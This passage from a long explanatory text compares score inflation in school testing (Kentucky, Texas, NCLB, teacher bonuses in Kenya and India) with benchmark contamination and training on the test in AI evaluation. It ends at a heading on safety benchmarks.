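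Koretz and Barron's 1998 report for the research organisation RAND, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, compared the gains on the two tests. Because the tests use different scales, the report expressed the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

| Kentucky pupils | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
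|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4, 1992–1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, grade 8, 1992–1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Reading, grade 4, 1992–1994 | 0.76 | −0.03 |

In mathematics, about three quarters of the gain on Kentucky's state test did not appear on NAEP. The remaining quarter was probably real learning, but the state's rewards did not necessarily cause it, because NAEP mathematics scores were rising across the country at the time. An audit test shows how much of a gain is real, but identifying its cause also requires a comparison group.

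Kentucky teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) also attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. By January 1998, a draft review for the state legislature had recommended changing the programme before schools received any more rewards or sanctions (Education Week, 1998).

Texas had a similar dispute. During the 1990s its pupils improved much more on the state test, TAAS, than on NAEP. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, a RAND report, raised serious questions about the TAAS gains. Its researchers had also given three other tests to pupils in 20 elementary schools. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that in this sample TAAS scores lacked the usual link between poverty and low marks. Another RAND team had recently compared states on NAEP and judged Texas more favourably.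 Both teams could be right, since a state can make real progress even if its own test exaggerates it.

### Seven ways to prepare a class

The phrase "teaching to the test" covers very different activities, seven of which Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) distinguish in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*.

| Response to the test | Example | Does the gain carry over to an audit test? |
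|---|---|---|
| Teaching more | Extra hours of mathematics | Yes |
| Working harder | More demanding lessons and homework | Yes |
| Working more effectively | A better way of explaining fractions | Yes |
| Reallocation | Moving time from untested topics to tested ones | Partly, depending on the topics |
| Alignment | Matching lessons to the standards behind the test | Partly, for the same reason |
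| Coaching | Practising the test's usual question formats | Mostly not |
| Cheating | Giving pupils the answers | No |

Reallocation causes the most disagreement because nobody is doing anything dishonest. Suppose a mathematics course has ten topics, and its test covers the same five every year. A teacher who spends more time on those five and less on the rest might raise pupils' marks on the tested topics by 10 points and lower their marks on the others by 10. The pupils know the answers they give on the test, but they know no more of the course as a whole. If the neglected topics were unimportant, this would be an improvement. The score is inflated because parents and officials treat it as a measure of mathematics in general.

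Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that even a test closely aligned with a good curriculum covers only part of what matters, so scores inflate if teachers neglect the rest. He was responding to the claim that teaching to such a test is simply teaching the curriculum. Kentucky's test was based on the state's own standards, and its scores showed some of the worst inflation on record. Koretz also pointed out that teachers can inflate scores only if they can predict something about the next test, such as its content, format or scoring. Very close alignment makes a test easier to predict. AI researchers write new questions to test language models for the same reason.

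A pupil's first hour of coaching in how to use a multiple-choice answer sheet may make the score more accurate, as may teaching a model the answer format a marking program expects. Further practice mostly inflates the score.

Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that 4 to 5 percent of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after the city attached serious consequences to its test. Schools have also used methods outside the seven categories. For example, David Figlio and Joshua Winicki found that school districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on test days.

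### When the audit test measures something else

No two tests cover exactly the same material, so a gain that appears on one but not the other could be real learning that the second test doesn't measure. For example, a state might teach and test more statistics. If its pupils improve at statistics but NAEP has few questions on it, their real progress will look like score inflation when the two tests are compared.

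Koretz replied that the designers of Kentucky's test meant it to measure much the same things as NAEP. He told Education Week (2008) that the two sets of scores should have moved more or less together. A difference in content would have to be very large to account for three quarters of a gain in mathematics, though it could more plausibly explain a small gap.

Few parents care how well their children do on "mathematics as tested by Test B but not Test C", as Koretz and colleagues put it in 1991. If a gain disappears on another reasonable test of third-grade mathematics, the gain is at least narrower than the public believes, even if the pupils learned something.

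An audit test can also miss some score inflation if it has the same format as the rewarded test, because coaching then raises both scores. The parallel form in the 1991 study was an extreme case, with almost no gap between the two scores. An audit test very unlike the rewarded test misses real learning, so using several different audit tests, as the 1991 researchers did, helps to separate learning from inflation.

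Small gaps between gains on state tests and gains on NAEP are common. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares 628 two-year changes in state test scores with the NAEP changes for the same state, grade and subject from 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic period. State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations and NAEP scores by 0.014. The difference is roughly half of what earlier studies found for selected states in the 1990s and 2000s. The paper does not attribute this gap to score inflation alone, since differences in test content could also produce it.

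NAEP, the audit test, is also imprecise. It typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, which gives a two-year change a typical error of 0.044 standard deviations, about as large as the average gap between the two tests. NAEP could therefore easily detect Kentucky's gap of 0.4, but it can't show whether a single state has an ordinary amount of inflation.

Gains on state tests still predicted NAEP gains somewhat. Estimates from reardon and colleagues imply that if one state's own test scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations more than another's over the same two years, its NAEP score would be expected to rise by about 0.02 more. Like the trial-level association from the heart studies, this estimate relates changes in one measure to changes in another. But states did not choose their policies at random, so the 0.02 is a forecast and not the effect of any particular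 policy.

### A national law with real gains in mathematics

In 2002 the No Child Left Behind Act required every state to test pupils regularly in reading and mathematics and to penalize schools that repeatedly missed their targets. Scores on the states' own tests are weak evidence of the Act's effect, for the reasons already given. States also set their own pass marks, and Fuller, Wright and colleagues (2007) found that most were well below NAEP's.

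Fuller and colleagues compared fourth-graders' NAEP scores before and after the law. After it, reading scores largely stopped improving and mathematics scores improved more slowly. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show that the law failed, because progress might have slowed even more without it.

Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared states where the law introduced consequences for schools with states that already had a similar system, where the law changed little. They measured how far NAEP scores in each group departed from their earlier trend. By their estimate, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation by 2007. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, particularly among low achievers, but none in reading in either grade.

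The fourth-grade gain is fairly strong evidence that pressure on schools can produce learning that shows up on a test with no consequences attached. This evidence depends on the assumption, which nobody can test directly, that without the law the two groups of states would have departed from their trends by the same amount. But the same law and pressure produced no real gain in reading at the same schools.

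### Bonuses for teachers in Kenya

A randomised trial avoids the assumption about trends. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya, 50 of which were randomly chosen to compete for prizes. Teachers won goods such as suits and tea sets, worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary, if their school scored well or improved enough on the government's district exams. The prize formula gave a very low mark to any pupil who did not sit the exams, so that teachers would not gain by encouraging weak pupils to drop out.

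A charity ran the programme and gave pupils separate exams that did not count towards the prizes. The effects by the second year, in standard deviations, were as follows.

| Measure | Effect of the programme | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that decided the prizes | 0.215 | 0.075 |
| Government exams, for pupils who sat them | 0.136 | 0.071 |
| Charity's exams, which earned no prizes | −0.017 | 0.064 |
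| Formula in the year after the prizes ended | 0.026 | 0.060 |

Most of the increase in the formula score came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. Pupils who sat them averaged 38 out of 100, while absent pupils were counted as scoring 15 in most subjects and 0 in English, or about 13 overall. Getting an average pupil to attend therefore added 25 points to that pupil's contribution without teaching the pupil anything. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which added 0.144 to the formula score, while better marks added 0.080.

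The better marks also seem to have come partly from coaching. Schools in the programme held more exam-preparation sessions, but teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework. On an English test, the programme had a larger effect on multiple-choice questions than on questions where pupils had to write in the answer. Kenyan teachers commonly tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank.

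Seventy-five percent of teachers said they had set more homework because of the programme, but pupils in the two groups of schools reported no difference in the amount.

The comparison of the exams is weaker than the table suggests, because the estimates are imprecise and the difference between the effects on the government's and the charity's exams is not statistically significant. In the first year, when the charity's exams were also multiple-choice, the programme had similar small effects on both. The effects differed in the second year, when teachers understood the prizes better but the charity had also switched mostly to write-in questions. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that broader learning had declined, and they accept that it may have improved moderately without their data detecting it.

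A higher mark can benefit a Kenyan pupil who has learned nothing more, because exam results decide who gets into secondary school. But a pupil who gains a place takes it from another, so coaching helps the pupil who receives it without making the country better educated. The interventional claim can therefore hold for one outcome and fail for another, even when the change in scores is the same.

### A similar scheme in India

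A similar scheme in India raised scores on questions and subjects it didn't reward. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports on 300 government schools in Andhra Pradesh, randomly split into three groups of 100. One group received bonuses based on the scores of each teacher's own pupils, another received bonuses based on the whole school's scores, and the third received none. The average bonus was about 3 percent of annual pay.

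After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language, the two subjects that counted towards teachers' bonuses. They did better both on questions that resembled their textbook exercises and on questions that tested the same ideas in unfamiliar ways. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count towards bonuses. If teachers had only shifted effort away from those subjects, scores in them would have fallen.

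As in Kenya, teachers in the bonus schools were absent as often as those in the comparison schools, but they reported giving more homework, extra classes and practice tests. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that exam technique might still explain some of the wider gains, since some of the questions were multiple-choice and technique carries over between subjects. Later results make it less likely that technique explains all of the gains. Muralidharan (2012), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, found that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.52 in science. Exam technique would probably have stopped adding much to scores long before the fifth year.

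The trials differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered. The Indian tests included conceptual questions as well as routine ones, which made coaching less useful, and half of the Indian bonus schools paid teachers for their own pupils' results. The Kenyan programme was openly temporary, so its teachers had less reason to work on improvements that would take time. Both schemes raised scores on the tests that earned rewards, and only the results on other tests showed how much more the Indian pupils had gained.

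### Better practice with a chatbot, worse exams without it

Pupils can also score higher because they had help with the work. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and pupils then worked through practice problems. Some classes had only their books and notes, some could also use a standard chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and others could use a tutoring version instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with correct solutions and common mistakes. At the end of each session, all pupils took an exam on the same material without books or a chatbot.

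| Compared with books and notes only | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

In this trial the unaided exam served as the audit test. The objection about different content is weak here, because the exam covered what pupils had just practised. Many pupils with the standard chatbot asked it for the answer, which probably explains why they learned less. Like the heart drugs, the standard chatbot improved one measure, the practice score, while directly harming the outcome. The tutoring version avoided that harm and raised practice scores much more, but it did not measurably raise exam scores.

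A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the tutoring version first, the standard chatbot second and the books last. In the exam, pupils who had practised with books did as well as those who had used the tutoring version and better than those who had used the standard chatbot. Yet the pupils who had used the standard chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others.

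The result depends on treating pupils' unaided performance as the goal. For an adult who will always have a chatbot, the aided score may matter more. Pupils also took the exams directly after practice, so the trial does not show whether the differences lasted for months, or whether pupils would have learned to use the chatbot better over a full school year.

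## Fresh questions and deliberate exposure to the test

An audit test for an AI model needs questions that cannot have been in the model's training data. Researchers usually produce them by repeating the steps that created the original benchmark, then compare each model's scores on the old and new questions. A lower score on the new questions is hard to interpret by itself, because they may be harder. To isolate the effect of preparation, researchers have to control it by training models on some of the test material and holding back the rest.

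### A second ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image-recognition models against the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, and many suspected that some of the progress was adaptation to those particular pictures. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test of 10,000 images, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from roughly the same years, and paid online workers to confirm what each showed, as ImageNet's makers had done. They also built a new test for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller pictures.

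Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, equivalent to about five years of progress, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models barely changed. The best model on the old ImageNet test fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, while AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. On a line fitted to all the models, each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one.

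Later models lost slightly less accuracy than older models when the pictures changed. They should have lost more if their lead had come from adaptation to the original pictures. This is good evidence that a decade of work on raising the ImageNet score also made models better at recognising new photographs of the same kind.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder, and they offer a simple model of what that would do. If a model has skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

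accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. Suppose all images are equally difficult, so that σ is 0. With μ at 0, models with skills of 1.0 and 0.5 get 84 and 69 percent right. If μ rises to 0.4, they get 73 and 54 percent. Both scores fall by more than 10 points and the order holds, although neither model had prepared for the first test. The gap between them also widens, from 15 points to 19. Since a harder test can widen gaps by itself, the slope of 1.1 on ImageNet rules out heavy adaptation by later models but not a small amount.

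The choice of pictures had a large effect on scores. Recht and colleagues built three tests from one pool of pictures, selecting them by the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed the named object. On the pictures with the highest agreement, models averaged 2 points above their original scores. They averaged 3 points below on pictures with at least 70 percent agreement, and 12 points below on pictures chosen to match the original test's agreement.

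Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so luck affected the agreement figures. The Flickr pool probably contained more hard pictures than ImageNet, and some of these got into the new test because their ten workers happened to approve them. They compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The chosen coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but will land heads only about half the time in later flips.

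When 40 new workers judged each picture, agreement averaged 85 percent for the original test and 81 percent for the new one. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop were unexplained. Treating the whole drop as score inflation would have overstated the inflation about threefold.

### From web photographs to practical tasks

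Many people use image models to classify their own pictures, such as medical scans or satellite images. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) further trained 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 percent, on six practical tasks and checked how much better the models with higher ImageNet scores did. The figures below cover models above 70 percent on ImageNet, and every task is scored from 0 to 100.

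| Task | Gain per extra ImageNet point | Correlation with ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

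A clinic that replaced a 72 percent ImageNet model with an 82 percent one could therefore expect only about 0.1 points of improvement in grading eye disease, even though the ten-point gain would have held up on Recht and colleagues' new photographs.

Nearly every model already scored above 98.5 percent on the satellite task, so there was little left to gain. A lack of room to improve doesn't explain the eye-disease result. Fang and colleagues retrained some of their models with larger images, extra data and more varied distortions of the training pictures, which raised their scores by at least 3 points. ResNet-50 then scored 89.6, and ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored 89.0. The winner of a public competition on the same task had reached 93.6.

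Whether a higher ImageNet score came with better results on practical tasks also depended on how the developer raised it. Fang and colleagues tried two methods of distorting training pictures, AugMix and RandAugment. Both improved ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but only initial training with RandAugment also improved results on the practical tasks they checked.

Simon Kornblith and others had earlier found that models with higher ImageNet scores did consistently better on twelve other image collections, all drawn from the web like ImageNet. Fang and colleagues suspect that this shared source explains the difference, though similarity to ImageNet is a poor guide to individual tasks. Protein identification benefited most, even though its microscope images look nothing like ImageNet's, while leaf diagnosis, which uses ordinary photographs, hardly benefited.

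### Direction and level

Koyejo draws on the ImageNet result to distinguish two uses of benchmarks. One is as a compass that helps a developer tell which of two models is better, and the other is as a certificate that a model is good enough for some purpose. The rebuilt test supported the first use and undermined the second. A model that scored 78 percent on the original test could score roughly 66 or 80 percent on new pictures, depending on how the test's makers chose them, but it would keep about the same rank.

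The two uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A developer who misreads a benchmark score while using it to guide training wastes a training run. When a score is used to certify a system that isn't ready, the harm falls on people who had no part in the measurement. Koyejo thinks regulators have the hardest version of this problem. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing, but a regulator often needs evidence before release, from developers who are optimising for whatever threshold the rule sets.

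Koyejo limits the claim that a benchmark's ranking of models can serve as a compass. Recht and colleagues showed only that a ranking can survive a change to a fresh and somewhat harder test of the same task. The ranking can be wrong if some developers train for the benchmark more than others, or if models can score well without doing the task. A ranking is also always relative to a particular outcome. In Fang and colleagues' results, the ranking that held on new web photographs was almost useless for choosing a model to diagnose cassava leaves.

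An old test and a new one can also agree because they share a weakness. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by looking for a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If a second hospital's X-rays also show tubes in most of the sick patients, the model will score well on both sets. But it will fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

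Olawale Salaudeen and Koyejo examined several image collections that researchers use to test models on unfamiliar data. In many of them, a model's score on familiar data closely predicted its score on the unfamiliar data. They consider such collections unsuitable for checking whether a model relies on misleading cues, because relying on those cues doesn't lower its score. For medical uses, they recommend tests where scores on familiar data don't predict scores on unfamiliar data.

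### New arithmetic problems for language models

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. It became a standard test of mathematical reasoning, and by mid-2024 the best models scored above 95 percent. Because the problems were public, they could easily have entered the web text that developers train models on. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from any language model.

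GSM1k is a set of new problems matched to those in GSM8k by number of steps and size of answer. Three checks supported the match. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, human solvers finished an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both tests. A lower score on GSM1k is therefore unlikely to reflect harder problems.

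The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had real ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A model may have seen the old test and still show only a small drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models may have been able to solve the problems anyway, so exposure added little. A model that would get 95 of 100 problems right unaided can gain at most 5 points by memorising answers. Alternatively, leading developers may have removed the test from their data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company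 is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

The drops probably had causes besides leaked questions. Models that assigned a high probability to the old test's text, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to have larger drops, but there were exceptions. One Mistral model adapted for mathematics had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign an especially high probability to the text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about correct solutions reached it through a second model that graded its reasoning during training. The Llemma models had been trained on a few GSM8k problems but had almost no drop. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

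New problems in the same style can miss some of this inflation. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded benchmark questions, which the usual filters for leaked text do not catch. Scores also rose on held-out questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on questions that were only on similar topics did not produce this gain. Scores could therefore hold up on a rebuilt test that closely copies the original's style, even if the gain does not carry over to other tests, much as coaching's effect went undetected on the parallel form in the American school district.

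### Giving every model the same practice

A model can also get better at a kind of question without seeing any of the test. Developers add multiple-choice exercises or worked mathematics problems to the training data, and some choose their data by testing different mixtures on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It makes comparisons misleading when some models have had much more of it than others, though they don't regard it as cheating. They propose giving every model the same large amount of training on the task before comparing them.

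They applied this to 56 base models, which are models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The benchmarks were GSM8k and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. To compare models that had used different amounts of computing power in training, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

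| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with added practice over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further practice for both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first two rows show that the newer models' lead disappeared once every model had practised, but that lead could still have had a source other than practice. The last two rows come from an experiment on the older models alone. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a lead of about the same size by adding practice, then removed it by having every model practise. Practice is therefore the most plausible source of the original lead, although nobody can check the training data of most of the newer models.

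In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed only the question format. Newer models had almost no lead on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that don't normally list the possible answers. When the questions were rewritten as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When the options were no longer listed on MMLU, their lead fell to 0.8 points. So the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but they did not seem to know more. Leaked MMLU questions would not explain why newer models led on ARC and HellaSwag only when the questions were multiple choice.

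Whether such a lead counts as score inflation depends on the target outcome. Skill with multiple-choice questions is of little use to someone who wants a knowledgeable assistant. The GSM8k lead is harder to dismiss, because the practice material was about 600,000 mathematics problems, which may well teach mathematics. A pupil who uses the model as released would benefit from the 19 points, but a company that plans to train the model further on its own problems would not, because similar training would bring an older model up to the same level. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have the company's case in mind, since developers rarely deploy base models without further training.

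This remedy requires suitable practice material for each benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training data. Model rankings on GSM8k and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, were quite different before the adjustment but much closer afterwards, as they should be if both tests measure mathematical ability.

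### Exposing half the questions on purpose

None of these studies controlled what the models had originally seen. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, treats exposure as a treatment in a controlled experiment, with tasks on which ability cannot help. The experiment, published in September 2026, worked as follows:

1. Singh generated 2,048 tasks, half of them database queries in SQL and half short Python programs. Each task leaves one value open and offers four choices. For example, a program might have to select all records above a threshold of 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private registry determines the right choice for each task. The model sees the task's registry key, an arbitrary code, but nothing in the task reveals which value goes with it.
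2. A program ran all four choices on hidden data. Singh kept a task only if one choice passed every check and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them.
3. Singh divided the tasks into halves A and B, balancing them by type of task and position of the right answer.
4. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. Adapter A learned the registry entries for half A, and adapter B those for half B. Each entry appeared 64 times, and the rest of the training material was of the same kind and amount.
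5. The model answered every task 16 times with each adapter. The effect of exposure is the average, over all tasks, of accuracy with the adapter that had learned the entry minus accuracy with the adapter that had not.

The calculation compares each task with itself, so the exposed tasks cannot have been easier than the unexposed ones. Both sides also had the same amount of extra training. Without exposure, a model can only guess, so any accuracy above 25 percent must come from the registry entries.

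Singh also tested two changed versions of each task. One reworded it, and the other renamed the tables, columns or data fields.

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect on original task | Effect when reworded | Effect when renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
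| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

All twelve effects are clearly above zero. In terms of the earlier worked example, preparation raised the score while ability stayed fixed. Rewording the questions removed almost none of this gain, so a developer who checks for exposure that way can miss it completely. But this result depends partly on the design, because the reworded tasks kept the same registry key, a code that a model can recognise and that ordinary arithmetic problems don't have.

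The effect sizes depend on Singh's experimental choices. Singh scaled down each adapter's influence on the model by a factor between 0.28 and 0.44, and used much more randomness to generate Gemma's SQL answers than the rest. Full-strength adapters might have produced quite different numbers. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half in each setting, so the margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

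### How the number of exposures matters

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch on web text mixed with anywhere from 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored close to those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum.

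These models had memorised the solutions word for word. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores dropped back to about zero. Singh's registry key probably explains most of the contrast with LeakScale, although the training methods also differed. Scores also fell when the models chose each next word with a commonly used level of randomness rather than none, by a factor of up to 40 for heavily exposed models and about 2 for lightly exposed ones.

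Further training could worsen a model's test result while improving the model. Schaeffer and colleagues took models that had already seen the test and trained them on MATH's separate practice problems. Models that had seen more than 10 copies of the test became worse at predicting its solutions, because they were forgetting what they had memorised. But in 14 of 17 conditions, the same training improved the models' predictions on problems with changed numbers. A developer who chose the version with the best public test result would therefore have discarded the better model.

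The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and without exposure the models could solve almost none of the problems. The experiment therefore cannot show how memorised answers combine with real ability in a model that has both.

Models also forget answers they saw early in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted answers from seven benchmarks early in a training run. Much of the benefit had faded by the end, but it was still detectable for questions whose answers had appeared 144 times. Oddly, there was also an effect for questions whose answers had appeared the fewest times, but none for those in between. The paper suggests this happened because the groups of questions differed from the start. LeakScale avoids this problem by comparing each question with itself.

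### Why an exposure effect is not a correction factor

Subtracting a standard amount from a score does not reliably correct for possible exposure, because the gain varies by model and programming language. In Singh's results, exposure helped Gemma three times as much as Mistral in SQL but helped Mistral more in Python. The possible gain also depends on how many questions a model would have answered correctly anyway. Memorising every answer on a 100-question test adds 70 points for a model that would have got 30 right, and 10 points for one that would have got 90 right. Subtracting Singh's 10.66 points from a score on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark with its own history of exposure, may therefore not give the model's true score.

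Buyers also usually don't know how much exposure a model had to the test, because most developers don't publish their training data. A developer, however, can run an exposure experiment on the benchmark and model in question. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) shows how to combine such an experiment with an audit test. It adds five copies each of GSM8k and MBPP, a programming benchmark, to the training data, then tests the models on both and on a similar benchmark for each subject, which it keeps out of training. Singh recommends that benchmark makers keep private variants of their tasks and measure the effect of exposure before anyone relies on the scores.

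## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

A model that has seen the test questions can score higher without becoming more capable. A model may also score higher on a safety benchmark because it has become more capable, even though its conduct hasn't changed. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, including many that developers present as evidence of safety. General capability is probably a common cause of these scores, but it doesn't improve every outcome that the safety scores are meant to measure.

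### One number for general capability

Researchers often summarise a model's results on many tests with principal component analysis (PCA). They rescale each test's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is called the first principal component, and it captures most of the variation if scores on different tests rise and fall together.

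The scores below are invented. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 30 | −2.20 | 35 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 40 | −1.86 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 50 | −0.17 | 45 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0.17 | 55 | 40 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 80 | 1.86 | 60 | 75 |
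| F | 80 | 80 | 70 | 2.20 | 70 | 60 |

Any two of the first three tests correlate at 0.886, so the component gives each test the same weight, 1/√3, or 0.577. Model A's rescaled scores are −0.88, −1.46 and −1.46, and its score on the component is 0.577 times their sum, or −2.20. The component accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.886)/3, or 92 percent, of the variation in the three tests. The models' ranking on capability correlates at 0.94 with their ranking on truthfulness and at −0.26 with their ranking on jailbreak resistance.

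Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families. The first principal component captured nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and the first three captured about 97 percent. Within each family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Researchers often use it to study honesty, but Ruan and colleagues treated it as one more measure of capability.

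Later estimates vary. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of newer benchmarks by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the first component accounted for about half of the variation.

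The choice of models affects these figures. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warned that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component captured 90 percent of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests, and 77 percent once each test's upward trend over time was removed. On four of those tests, the figure was 64 percent for models released after September 2024, but the sample included only four such models, too few to show that the general factor is weakening.

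### Why training for one score may not move another

A single factor can summarise benchmark scores well even if no single ability produces them. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each task needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

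Suppose a developer trains model C on knowledge questions and raises its knowledge score from 50 to 70. A regression across the six models predicts that its coding score will rise by about 18 points. In the contingent world, the coding score may not rise at all. The prediction can fail even in the deep world, because the training may improve only the model's answers to knowledge questions.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in a smaller second component. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on this component, meaning they were better at agentic tasks, where a model carries out many steps with software tools, and worse at vision and mathematics than their general capability would suggest. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the gains apparently did not extend to advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this evidence weak, partly because the second component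 was barely distinguishable from noise.

### The Safetywashing study

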